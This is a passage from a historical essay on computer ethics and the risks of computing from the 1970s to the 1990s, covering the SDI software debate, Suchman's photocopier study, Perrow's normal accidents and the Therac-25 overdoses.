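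Many senior researchers were uneasy about the boom. At a 1984 panel discussion, later printed in the American AI society's *AI Magazine*, Drew McDermott of Yale said that expectations were perhaps too high and that this might "eventually result in disaster". He meant that AI could lose its money and support, which was a reasonable fear because this had happened to British researchers ten years earlier. He wanted his colleagues to discipline themselves and educate the public to prevent such an "AI winter". Honest claims also protect users who might otherwise trust a bad program. But a warning against exaggeration could make it harder to discuss powerful machines, because anyone who took such machines seriously might seem to be adding to the hype.

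*AI Magazine* also printed essays about AI's effects outside the laboratory. In 1984 Nils Nilsson, who led AI research at SRI International, argued that AI would drastically reduce the need for human labour, and that people should welcome this because most of them would rather do something else with their time. The difficulty was that they depended on jobs for income. Nilsson had reached much the same position as the Triple Revolution committee of 1964, whose members had mostly been outsiders to computing. In a 1986 essay, the theologian Michael LaChat asked whether researchers would be entitled to create an artificial person at all. He compared this with a medical experiment, to which a person who does not yet exist cannot consent. The Serbelloni group had not listed this possible wrong to the machine among its dangers.

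By the end of the decade most discussions of risk concerned programs that people could buy. Rosenberg (1988), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*, considered how people might misuse expert systems, image processing, robotics and programs that handled ordinary language, and listed work, privacy and decision-making among the issues that most needed attention. In Britain the Council for Science and Society published a report in 1989 called *Benefits and Risks of Knowledge-Based Systems*, a broader name for expert systems. A hospital considering such a system needed to know whether its advice was sound and who would be responsible if it was wrong. In 1971, when nobody knew how to build a machine judge, Gregory had already asked who would be responsible if one made a mistake.

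## Computer ethics and the duties of computing professionals

When Richard Gregory asked in 1971 who would be responsible for a machine judge's mistakes, doctors and engineers had long had professional rules about responsibility, but computer scientists had only just begun to write theirs. People who thought computing needed its own ethics gave two main reasons. The first was that those who build computer systems know things about them that customers and the public cannot easily check, so they have a special duty to be careful and honest. The second was that computers let people do things that existing rules do not cover, such as copying a program while leaving the owner's copy untouched. Computer scientists mostly developed the first idea, and philosophers the second.

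### Codes and cases

American electrical engineers adopted principles of professional conduct in 1912, according to Müller, and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists, adopted guidelines in 1966. Donn Parker, who wrote about computer crime, promoted professional ethics over the following years. Bynum (2000), in *A Very Short History of Computer Ethics*, says that computer-aided bank robberies drew Parker to the subject. The ACM had a special interest group on computers and society from 1969. It also put Parker in charge of a committee to write a full code, which the ACM adopted in 1973 and has revised several times since, including in 2018.

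These codes had less force than a doctor's, because a programmer who left the ACM could go on working, unlike a doctor who lost their licence. Müller notes that the American electrical and telephone industries had won an exemption from the rule that engineers must be licensed, and he thinks this may be one reason computer scientists seldom regard themselves as bound by the ethos of engineers.

In 1977 Parker also invited professionals from several fields, most of them in computing, to judge 47 short invented stories. In one, described in *Unique Ethical Problems in Information Technology* (Maner, 1996), a police clerk regularly sends a company the arrest records of its new employees as a favour. Nine of the 33 people who analysed this case thought it raised no ethical issue. Parker did not say which professions the nine belonged to, so the result does not show that computing professionals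 lacked moral sense. It is still a problem for anyone who relies on a written code, because people who see no ethical issue have no reason to look up the rule.

Walter Maner, a philosopher by interest who taught computer science, disliked the popular remedy of training students to accept the profession's norms. He compared it to a university course on sexual relationships that aimed to instil "high standards" and discredited anyone who disagreed. He wanted students to learn to reason about moral questions, not to be taught the approved answers. This is a sensible view of a university course, but a profession also needs some rules that its members follow without arguing, such as the rule that a surgical team counts its instruments before closing a wound.

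### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

Parker's cases were about individuals who misused computers. In 1981 researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto centre started a mailing list about a larger danger, the part computers might play in a nuclear war. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) traces how the list became an organisation. One of the founders, Severo Ornstein, had worked on SAGE, a computerised American air-defence system. Researchers and students from Stanford joined, and Terry Winograd, who was turning against symbolic AI in the same years, wrote about the group's early discussions. In 1982 the group named itself Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). Its first president was Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist at Xerox who also worked in philosophy at Stanford. Its founding statement deplored the use of members'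 skills for weapons that contributed "less to our security than to our common peril".

CPSR modelled itself on Physicians for Social Responsibility, a group of doctors who opposed nuclear war as medical experts. CPSR's members disagreed about how to use their own expertise, and Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox, often led discussions about whether to argue that computerised weapons were wrong or only that they would not work. Computer scientists could make the technical argument with authority, and officials could not dismiss it as pacifism. But anyone who relied on it alone would have no objection left if engineers got the weapons to work.

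Members of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) who worked at Xerox faced fairly few consequences for their activism. Their managers did not support it but did not threaten them either. Elsewhere, some members lost opportunities because the military funded so much research. When the Cold War ended, CPSR turned to privacy and civil liberties, with money from the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Finn and DuPont argue that CPSR, which had begun by trying to limit computing, came to campaign for more of it.

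### Software for missile defence

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative, became known as Star Wars. Its planners imagined using sensors and weapons on the ground and in orbit to destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Computers would have to detect an attack, track the missiles, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check what they had hit. According to the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), the report of the programme's advisory panel on computing, a missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, and the last chance to stop a warhead, as it re-enters the atmosphere, might last 40 seconds.

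David Parnas, a software engineer with more than eight years' experience with military aircraft software, resigned from that panel on 28 June 1985 and enclosed eight short essays with his letter. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) stressed that he did not object to defence work in general. He argued that nobody could build this particular software and have good reason to trust it.

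He began by contrasting software with most other engineering. If a bridge holds ten tonnes and twenty tonnes, it will hold fifteen, because small changes in the load produce small changes in the strain. A program can handle one input correctly and fail completely on the next. Engineers would have to try every case to be sure, and there are far too many. In Maner's example, a simple routine that accepts a name and an address of 20 characters each and a ten-digit telephone number has about 10⁶⁶ possible inputs. At a trillion tests a second, five thousand years of testing would cover only about 10²³ of them.

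Parnas wrote that software becomes reliable in practice because people use it, find the faults and repair them. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter to fix software, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. Missile-defence software could not be made reliable this way, because its first realistic test would be a nuclear war that might be over in about an hour. The programmers would also have to make assumptions about warheads and decoys that the Soviet Union could change on the day, and they could not know which of their own sensors and computers would survive the first few minutes.

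Parnas did not expect AI to help. Designers of expert systems added a new rule whenever they met a case that the old rules did not cover, and he thought this produced programs whose failures nobody could predict. Enthusiasts always cited the success of the program that configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation, but he had read that it had become a "maintenance nightmare". An expert system also needs an expert to copy, and he doubted that anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

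### The rising moon

Smith (1985) made a more general argument at a conference in Budapest the same summer. *The Limits of Correctness* starts with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. In fact, the moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, a possibility the designers had not considered. The people who met to assess the alarm did not believe it, partly because the system was new and partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time.

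The Defense Department was then spending millions of dollars on program verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a program is correct. Smith considered whether such a proof would have prevented the alarm at Thule. Designers of any program start from a model, a simplified picture of the part of the world that matters for the task. Engineers who design traffic lights may model a vehicle as a large piece of metal, in which case a cyclist can wait at the crossing for a long time. The designers then write a specification, which states in the terms of the model what result they want, and a program, which gives the steps for producing it. A proof of correctness establishes that

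any system that follows the program will satisfy the specification.

Proving that a program meets its specification does not establish that the specification is what anyone wanted. Smith's example is a program for splitting a number C into factors. The specification requires two numbers A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets this specification, enters 14, and expects 2 and 7, but the program prints 1 and 14. The proof was sound, but the programmer had forgotten to exclude 1. If the programmer adds that neither number may be 1, the program can still print −1 and −14. Norbert Wiener's factory owner made the same kind of mistake by asking for as many bottles as possible.

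The error at Thule was in the model, which left out the moon. If the specification had been, roughly, to report missiles whenever strong echoes came from beyond the horizon, a program that reported missiles at moonrise would have satisfied it, and a proof would have confirmed this. Simulated tests can miss the same kind of error. The computer might have correctly classified thousands of simulated echoes from missiles, aircraft and meteors. Engineers would have included the moon in the tests only if somebody had already thought of it, and in that case the designers would have allowed for it in the program.

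Real use does test a program against the world, and this is how the Air Force discovered its program's mistake about the moon. The mistake did no great harm because people had time to doubt the computer. A system that has to fire within minutes of a launch leaves hardly any time for doubt. Smith did not think that putting a person in charge would solve this, since people also reason from partial models. He was just as uneasy about a person having to decide in a few seconds. He suggested that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down.

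Parnas also objected that the programs he had seen people prove correct were all well under 500 lines long. Smith cited an estimate of at least ten million lines for missile defence. Researchers can now verify much larger programs, which weakens Parnas's objection but not Smith's. Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist quoted by the blogger egdaylight, wrote decades later that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, and that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent.

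### The programme's defenders

The official in charge of battle management, Commander Offutt, told The New York Times (1985) that the programme was only research, and that he was convinced computer simulation could provide realistic tests. The rest of Parnas's panel gave a more detailed answer in December. They called battle management the "paramount" problem of strategic defence, and repeated an earlier Defense Department study's warning against designing the whole system first and writing the software to control it afterwards. But they thought engineers could develop adequate software within several years with the right overall design. They preferred many stations that needed little co-ordination with one another, so that engineers could test a small part of the system and infer how the whole would perform. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* similarly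 complained that critics imagined one enormous program in one command centre.

Dividing the system into small parts is a good answer to the worry about size, because each part is easier to test, but it does not correct a false assumption built into all of them. Suppose the Soviet Union launches 1,000 warheads at three layers of defence, each of which stops 80 per cent of whatever reaches it. If the layers fail independently, only eight warheads get through. But if all three rely on the same wrong assumption about decoys, they may miss the same 200.

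John McCarthy, who had also defended AI research against Joseph Weizenbaum, went further than the panel. In a letter, McCarthy (1985) wrote that the programme's opponents "have no basis in computer science for predicting its failure". He also argued that simulated battles could be more complex and stressful than a real attack. In a draft, *Computing for SDI* (1985), he said that no law of computer science ruled out verifying even the most complex program. He was right, and this put critics in computing at a disadvantage. As the historical study *Speaking as scientists* observes, physicists in the same debate could appeal to fundamental physical laws, whereas computer professionals had to argue about complex systems and how people produce them.

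However, Parnas argued from experience, rather than from a law, that nobody would ever have good grounds for confidence in the system, even though it might still have worked when needed. A harder simulation does not answer this argument, because the problem is what the simulation leaves out. Testing the Thule radar against twice as many simulated missiles, for example, would not have shown that it could mistake the moon for an attack.

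The two sides also had different goals. Parnas judged the software by Reagan's promise to make nuclear weapons obsolete, which would require near-perfection. The panel did not expect that of early versions, but thought a partial defence would be useful if it left Soviet planners unsure whether an attack would succeed. Software that nobody fully trusts might be good enough for that, but it would not be a good reason to give up any other protection. The United States never built the full system, so the argument was never tested in practice.

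Parnas and Weizenbaum debated two members of the panel, Danny Cohen and Charles Seitz, at MIT, and Bowyer (2002) later turned the debate into teaching material for computer ethics courses. The debate suits these courses because the disagreement was partly about what experts owe the public. Several people had told Parnas that they knew the software was impossible but wanted the programme to continue because it might pay for good research. He asked whether this was honest, given that Americans were spending the money in the hope of protection. In his letter he wrote that scientists and engineers had a duty to reply that "we have no technological magic". In *Star Wars Software*, Cohen and Seitz answered the panel's critics that its job had been technical and did not include proposing national policy. Experts can reasonably leave policy to elected politicians, but only if they tell those politicians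 plainly how far the machines can be trusted.

### Policy vacuums and invisible operations

In 1976 Maner was teaching medical ethics at Old Dominion University in Virginia when he noticed that cases often became harder, or changed in character, once a computer was involved. He proposed a separate branch of applied ethics, computer ethics, for problems "aggravated, transformed or created by computer technology". He later recalled that most people thought the name was a contradiction in terms. He taught a course, ran workshops around the United States and wrote a starter kit for teachers. One of the people he won over was the philosopher Terrell Bynum, who edited the journal *Metaphilosophy* and announced an essay competition on the subject in 1983.

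James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, argued in *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985) that computers are special because they are logically malleable. People can make them do anything that can be described as inputs, outputs and logical steps between the two, so computers keep giving people new things to do. There is often no rule about whether people should do these things, which Moor called a policy vacuum. Filling it may be difficult because people do not yet know how to describe the new thing, and Moor called this confusion a conceptual muddle. For example, before lawmakers could decide how to protect computer programs, they had to decide whether a program was more like a text, which copyright covers, or a process, which patents cover.

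He also expected computers to change the activities they were used for. Television networks had long used them to count votes. In the 1984 presidential election the networks announced the winner while people in more than half the states were still voting. This changed the question from how well computers could count votes in a fair election to whether an election was fair if some voters knew the result before they voted.

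Moor's other argument, which did not depend on any forecast, was that people usually see what goes into a computer and what comes out, but not what happens in between. A dishonest programmer can exploit this, like the one who had a bank's computer pay the fractions of a cent left over from interest calculations into his own account. A programmer may also build a value or an assumption into a program without intending harm, and sometimes without noticing. For example, before the serious accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979, its operators had trained on a simulator that could produce one fault leading to another, but never two unrelated faults at once, which is what they faced in the accident.

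Finally, some calculations are too long for anyone to check, even if people understand the program. Moor's example was the 1976 proof that four colours are enough for any map, which took more than a thousand hours of computer time. He saw the same problem in using computers to help decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Computers make mistakes, and there may be no time to check their reports, but he thought deciding without them might be even more dangerous. Parnas and Smith had concentrated on the danger of relying on computers. Moor wanted a policy that compared this with the danger of relying on people alone, which is a fairer way to judge any particular system.

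Brey (2000) complained that computer ethics after Moor dealt mainly with known controversies and with how people use computers, and neglected design. Moor's definition encouraged this focus, since he described a typical problem as one about how people should use the technology. But in his simulator example, the designers caused the problem before any operator used the machine, so his own examples were broader than his definition.

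### Whether computer ethics is unique

By the 1990s computer ethicists were arguing about whether their subject contained anything new. Maner defended a weaker claim, that computers change some moral problems so much that they need separate study, and a stronger one, that computers create some problems that would not otherwise exist. His test was to look for a comparable case involving a machine other than a computer. If people's moral judgements about that case carry over easily to the computer case, the problem is not unique.

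One of Maner's examples is a hospital in Washington whose computer system broke down on 19 September 1989. The system counted days from 1 January 1900 and stored the total in a space that could hold no number larger than 32,767, and that day the count reached 32,768. Maner did not think a car's mileage counter was comparable, because when it runs out of digits and returns to zero, the brakes and engine keep working. Another example is theft in tiny amounts. A bank programmer who takes half a cent a month from each of 100,000 accounts collects $6,000 a year, and no customer loses enough to complain about. A dealer who kept back a cup of heating oil from every delivery would hardly find it worth the trouble. Maner also denied that copying software is ordinary theft, because the owner still has the program afterwards.

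Deborah Johnson, who had published the field's first textbook, saw the ethical problems raised by computers as new species of familiar ones. Johnson (2001) argued in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues* that they always involve ideas such as privacy, harm, property and responsibility, and that people would not otherwise recognise them as moral problems. But she did not think anyone could apply the old rules mechanically. Whether an email deserves privacy depends partly on whether people compare it to a postcard or a sealed letter, and the technology does not determine which comparison is right. When courts applied copyright to software, she wrote, they were partly deciding what software was. She also warned that people who copy old arrangements are assuming those arrangements were good.

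Johnson's argument is more convincing. Maner's test allows comparisons only with other machines, for no obvious reason. Someone who climbs a fence to watch a play also deprives the owner only of a fee, and most people can apply their judgment of that case to copied software. The hospital's breakdown was a new kind of failure, but it raised a moral question as old as building: whether the designers had been careless with patients' safety. Maner himself admitted that after fifteen years the field had not found enough core issues of its own to define it.

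He was also right that people cannot apply an old principle until they understand the new facts, and with computers, understanding the facts may take most of the effort. Everyone in the missile-defence dispute could agree that experts should not promise what they cannot deliver. They disagreed about what software could deliver, a question they could not have settled with a general book on ethics.

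### Whether Wiener founded the field

Bynum holds that Wiener founded computer ethics in the early 1940s, while working on anti-aircraft guns, and gave it a complete foundation in *The Human Use of Human Beings* in 1950. In *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, Bynum finds in the 1950 book the view that the purpose of human life is to flourish by learning and adapting. He also finds principles of freedom, equality and benevolence, and a fourth principle that the state should restrict freedom no more than it must. Wiener could use these ideas to argue, for example, that factory owners should not automate without regard for the workers they displaced.

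Wiener wrote about many of the field's later subjects long before Parker or Maner did, and he followed much the same steps as they did when he discussed automatic factories. He foresaw a problem, asked which human values it threatened, and looked for people who could prevent it. But Bynum supports his wartime date with a passage published in 1948, in which Wiener said he had long seen the machines' potential for good and evil. The passage is evidence that Wiener worried early, but not that he was doing ethics during the war. Bynum also named the four principles himself. He concedes that Wiener's discussions are often "casual and incomplete" where readers most want rigour, so he has to reconstruct the method from what Wiener did.

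Founding a field also usually means that other people take up the work. Bynum says that Wiener never used the term "computer ethics" and that the subject remained almost undeveloped until the mid-1960s. In Bynum's account, Parker came to it through computer crime and Maner through medical ethics, and he describes no debt to Wiener in either case. Maner did write in 1996 that Wiener would be pleased to see his work "bearing late fruit", but by then people in the field were looking for its origins. It is more accurate to call Wiener the first major writer on the subject and to credit the field to the people who gave it a name, courses, codes and a textbook.

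### Machines that act morally

Computer ethicists had written about the duties of people, but in the 2000s some researchers began to ask how machines themselves could act morally, a subject they called machine ethics. Moor (2006), in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics*, distinguished four levels of ethical agent. An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose use has moral consequences. An implicit ethical agent has safety or honesty built into its design, as a cash machine does when it pays out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent represents moral principles and reasons from them about what to do. A full ethical agent would also have consciousness and the other qualities that make people responsible for what they do.

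Most safe machines are implicit ethical agents, and for a narrow task this is usually enough. An autopilot, for example, does not need to be able to explain why crashing is wrong. The case for explicit ethical agents is that designers cannot foresee every situation in which a more independent machine will have to act, so it may need principles to work from. But following principles can also cause problems. Moor pointed out that a robot that took Isaac Asimov's first law seriously, including its clause against allowing people to come to harm through inaction, might roam the world trying to protect everyone from all harm.

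Smith had already considered this idea in 1985, when he discussed people who wanted to make up for the lack of real tests by building responsibility and morality into the computers. He did not rule it out, but he noted that people can be responsible without knowing what responsibility consists of, and he judged the AI of the time to be about as close to it as mosquitoes were to flying to the moon. He added that even a truly responsible machine would sometimes do the wrong thing, because it would still have to act on a simplified model of the world. A computer at Thule with excellent moral principles would still have mistaken the moon's radar echo for an attack if its model did not include such echoes.

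## Social studies of computing and the causes of harm

The false alarm at Thule, Greenland, happened because the designers had not thought of the moon, and people could understand that without visiting the site. Other failures are harder to explain without watching people use the system. Sociologists and anthropologists who watched people work with computers argued that much of the harm came from the way organisations designed, sold and used the machines. On this view, the same program may be safe in one clinic and dangerous in another, so researchers have to study it where people use it.

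### Computerisation as a social movement

Rob Kling of the University of California, Irvine, earned a doctorate in AI before he began studying organisations. In 1978 he described a computer system that welfare agencies in an American city, which he called Riverville, used to keep track of their clients. The system gave the agencies few clear benefits in running their services. Its main use was to make them look efficient to the federal officials who funded them, which testing the program alone would not have shown.

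Kling wanted to explain why organisations kept buying systems that produced such modest results. In 1988 he and Suzanne Iacono argued that computing spread partly as a social movement does, through people who shared a vision and recruited others to it. Elliott and Kraemer (2008) define a computerisation movement as one that promotes the adoption of computing within organisations and society. Kling and Iacono counted AI as one, along with office automation and personal computing. Supporters tended to believe that more computing was always better, that nobody lost out from it, and that uncooperative people were the main obstacle. This last belief can do direct harm. If nurses avoid a system because it mixes up prescriptions, a manager who blames their attitude will send them on a training course instead of having the system fixed.

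A movement can be right, as the campaigners for clean drinking water were. Kling's account explains why an organisation may buy a system before it has good evidence, but somebody still has to find out how well the system works. He therefore preferred writers who reported what they had observed. In *Reading "All About" Computerization*, he predicted that utopian accounts would dominate the 1990s, because careful studies "portray a more ambiguous world" and capture the imagination less. He considered anti-utopian writing similarly imaginative. Joseph Weizenbaum and John McCarthy could both have learned from Kling's preference for observation, since neither had studied any patients when they argued about computer therapy.

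### People and a photocopier

Customers complained to Xerox that one of its large photocopiers was too complicated, which puzzled the designers. Lucy Suchman, who worked there, spent about 20 hours watching new users in real offices. They were plainly confused, and she was too, so she decided to film people using the machine. In one film, Allen Newell, a founder of AI, and the computational linguist Ron Kaplan struggled to make two-sided copies, which suggests that the problem was not a lack of intelligence in the users.

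Xerox tried to solve the problem with an expert help system. Duguid (2013) explains in *On rereading* that the idea was to design a machine that understood its users if they could not understand it. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, her doctoral thesis and later a well-known book, Suchman (1985) studied what happened when people used the system. She filmed first-time users as they worked, without intervening, on tasks she knew caused trouble. She encouraged them to work in pairs because two people who share a task tell each other what they think is going on.

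Users answered questions on a screen about their originals and the copies they wanted. The program treated the answers as the user's goal, selected a plan, and displayed it one step at a time. Each display ended with an action the machine could detect, such as closing a cover or selecting "Start". To choose the next display, the program started at the last step of the plan and worked backwards until it found a condition the user had not yet met. For copying from a book, it checked whether the control panel was set, the document handler was raised and the cover was closed.

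This could work very well. When one pair decided to repeat a job at a reduced size with the book already in place, the program skipped straight to the instruction to press Start, as a helpful colleague might have done. But it registered only that the cover was closed. It had no record of what the pair had done before and could not detect whether anything was on the glass.

Suchman arranged her record of each session in four columns: actions the machine could not detect, actions it could detect, what the machine displayed, and the designer's reasons for the display. Almost everything that let her follow what people were trying to do, including their talk and pointing, fell into the first column.

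One pair of users wanted five two-sided copies of a bound document. The copier could make two-sided copies only from loose sheets, so the procedure began with making a single loose master copy. A display had explained this, but they had not taken it in. When one copy came out, one of them said, "We're supposed to have 5 copies and we only got one." Suchman called this a false alarm, because nothing had gone wrong. When the machine displayed the next instruction, the pair studied it for a way to fix the supposed fault.

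She called the opposite case a garden path. Two users wanted four copies of a document with several pages. The instructions were to load all the pages together, but they loaded only the first, and the machine made four copies of it. "So it made four of the first?" one of them asked. Anyone who knew the copier would have recognized the mistake from that question. The display correctly showed that the copies had been made, which seemed to confirm that all was well. One of the users then took out page one and put in page two. The program required an empty tray before it could finish the job, so the job stalled while she waited for the machine to continue.

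Other users got caught in a loop. When instructed to close the document cover, they closed the whole attachment that held it, which returned the machine to an earlier state, and the display again showed the instruction to open the attachment. Some took the repeated instruction for the next step, and others thought they must have done the step badly the first time. A person who repeats an instruction usually means that something needs correcting, but the machine repeated this one only because a switch had changed.

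Suchman concluded that plans do not determine what people do. She compared a European navigator, who plots a course and tries to stay on it, with a navigator from Truk in the Pacific, who sets off towards a destination and responds to wind, waves and stars along the way. The Trukese navigator can point to the destination at any moment but cannot describe the course. She held that people always act essentially as the Trukese navigator does, however carefully they plan. They use plans to prepare for action and to explain it afterwards. *Planmessighet og hverdagsliv* (Svein, 2023) quotes her comparison of a plan with a map, which does not control where a traveller goes.

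A sensor that counted pages could have detected the garden path. Suchman considered such a test and answered that it would only be a substitute for listening to the users, and that other misunderstandings would be harder to test for. She was right about that copier, but an assistant that understands speech could now answer the question about the four copies and probably correct the mistake. Her films are therefore better evidence of a habit among designers than of the limits of machines. Designers assume that users are following the plan and take any action that fits it as proof that they have understood. She had also chosen difficult jobs and inexperienced users, so the study does not show how often such trouble occurs.

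### What expert-system builders left out

Unlike Suchman, who studied people using an expert system, the anthropologist Diana Forsythe studied the builders of such systems, who called themselves knowledge engineers. *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (Forsythe, 1993) draws on extended field research in their laboratories. Forsythe noticed that they used the word "work" selectively. When they described their own jobs, they talked about solving problems and writing programs, and tended to leave out the meetings, messages and favours that took up much of the day.

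Knowledge engineers left out the same kind of thing when they described other people's jobs. They usually interviewed a specialist and turned the answers into rules. Suppose a doctor says that she prescribes a certain drug for a certain infection. She may not mention that she telephones the pharmacist when the dose looks odd, or that she asks a nurse whether the patient is likely to finish the course, because neither she nor the engineer counts these as medical knowledge. The finished program would then prescribe the drug without making either check.

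Builders of expert systems said that their programs tended to "fall off the knowledge cliff", meaning that they did well on familiar cases and failed abruptly on others. The builders considered this a purely technical problem, which more rules or a better program would solve. Forsythe argued that the failures also came from the builders' own unspoken assumptions about what knowledge is. If she was right, adding rules from more interviews would not help much, because the interviews would keep leaving out the same things.

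Roy, in *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, a paper for an MIT course, objected that Forsythe had concentrated too narrowly on the engineers. Any formal way of representing knowledge commits its users to a view of what exists and how to reason about it, so the notation will exclude some of what an expert knows. The two explanations suggest different remedies, and a fairly simple comparison could help decide between them. One team would build a system from interviews, and another would use the same notation but spend a month watching the experts first. If both systems failed on the same cases, Roy's explanation would seem more likely. Forsythe's fieldwork established what the builders left out, but could not by itself show how many of the failures these omissions caused.

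### Where bias comes from

In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, who studied values in computing, published "Bias in Computer Systems", an analysis of 17 systems. They called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminated against some people, and they classified bias by its source.

Pre-existing bias comes from society or from the people who commission and design the system. One example was a program that applied the British Nationality Act. The law counted a man as the father of only his legitimate children, but a woman as the mother of all her children. Because the program followed the law correctly, it treated mothers and fathers differently.

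Technical bias comes from the limits of the equipment or from design decisions. Early airline reservation systems could not fit every suitable flight on one small screen, so designers had to choose an order. If the screen holds five of 20 flights and busy travel agents mostly book from the first screen, a rule that regularly puts one airline at the top will take customers away from the others.

Emergent bias appears only after people start to use a system, often because society has changed. The programme that assigned American medical graduates to hospitals dated from the early 1950s, when nearly all graduates were men. It had no good way to place two graduates who wanted to live in the same city. This put couples at a disadvantage, but it hardly mattered until many more women became doctors and married their classmates.

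A careful reader of the law could find the first of these problems before anyone wrote the program, and a tester could find the second in the laboratory. Nobody could have found the third by examining the assignment programme in 1952, because the people it would harm were not yet taking part in it. Emergent bias is therefore the best argument for continuing to study a system after it is in use.

### Accidents in complex systems

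Charles Perrow, an American sociologist of organisations, applied this kind of research to accidents. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the accident at Three Mile Island, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. Other instrument readings led them to think there was too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Perrow thought it unfair to put most of the blame on people who had acted sensibly on what they could see.

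He classified systems by two properties. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not intend and the operators cannot easily observe. In a tightly coupled system, each event follows quickly from the one before, leaving little time to stop and think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mix-up over examination rooms can usually wait until the next morning. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, so small failures there can combine before anyone understands what is happening.

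The number of possible combinations explains why testing the parts is not enough. Among n parts there are

n(n − 1)/2 pairs,

so 1,000 parts make 499,500 pairs, even before anyone considers three failures at once. Perrow called the resulting disasters normal accidents, because they follow from the way the system is built, even if they are rare. He warned that extra alarms and backup devices could make matters worse by adding new interactions. He also saw a conflict in how to run such places. Tight coupling calls for strict central control, whereas complexity calls for people on the spot who are free to improvise. He recommended giving up nuclear power altogether.

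Researchers at Berkeley answered Perrow with studies of aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people ran complex, fast-moving and dangerous systems with remarkably few accidents. The researchers credited training, constant communication and a willingness to let junior staff stop an operation. Their studies are good evidence that organisations can reduce the danger, but not that they can remove it. Perrow could always reply that the accident had not happened yet, which makes his theory hard to refute.

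### The Therac-25

The best-documented early case of software killing people involved the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and government records. They rejected the idea of a single cause and described most accidents as system accidents, a term Perrow had also used.

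The Therac-25 could treat shallow tissue with a beam of electrons or deeper tissue with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a beam about 100 times as strong at a target, and the resulting X-rays passed through a filter before reaching the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. If the strong beam came on with the wrong equipment in position, the patient could receive many times the intended dose. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical devices to prevent this. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

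One programmer had written that software over several years, with very little documentation. In a 1983 safety analysis, AECL left out programming errors because it assumed that testing had dealt with them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

Eleven hospitals and clinics installed the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses. A normal single treatment was about 200 rads.

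| Date | Place | Estimated dose in rads | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | AECL told the hospital's physicist that the fault he suspected was impossible |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | AECL blamed a faulty switch, though it could not reproduce the failure |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown | AECL wrote that its machine could not have caused the injury |
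| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | AECL's engineers found nothing and suggested an electrical problem |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 in AECL's test | The hospital's physicist found out how to reproduce the fault |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | AECL found a different software fault |

Both patients in Tyler died from their overdoses, and the second patient in Yakima died from complications related to his overdose. The woman in Marietta lost her breast and the use of her arm. When she told the technician that the machine had burned her, the technician said this was not possible.

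In Tyler the operator had typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets. If she finished the correction within that time, one part of the program used the new entry and another kept the old one, so the turntable moved to the position for electrons while the beam kept its settings for X-rays. The physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could produce the fault at will, and then had to explain to AECL that it never appeared unless the correction was typed quickly.

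The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and indicated that the patient had received much too small a dose. Operators were used to such messages. At another clinic, about 40 low-dose warnings appeared on some days. In March the operator pressed a key to proceed, as she normally did, while the patient was trying to get up from the table. She could not see or hear the patient because the video link to the treatment room was unplugged that day and the intercom was broken. Like the users of Suchman's copier, she had only a display to go by, and what it showed was consistent with a harmless explanation.

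AECL's response also contributed to the harm. After the accident in Hamilton, it changed the switch and claimed to have made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. The staff in Yakima later said this claim was one reason they had not suspected the machine. AECL also told them there had apparently been no similar injuries elsewhere. American rules at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries to the government.

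The strongest evidence about causes comes from the older Therac-20. At the University of Chicago, fuses blew whenever a new class of students started practising on one. The physicist Frank Borger traced this to the same software error that had killed the patients in Tyler. The Therac-20's separate circuits had kept the beam from turning on, so the error had only been a nuisance. Leveson and Turner argued from this that safety is a property of the whole system in which people use software, and that fixing one bug at a time would not be enough because there is always another.

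The case supports Perrow's view that operators often get the blame for failures that others built in. It fits less well with his pessimism, because a fairly simple protective circuit would have prevented the deaths in Tyler, and AECL had chosen to leave it out. In 1987 American and Canadian regulators told hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment, and AECL added independent hardware protection.

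### McCarthy's review

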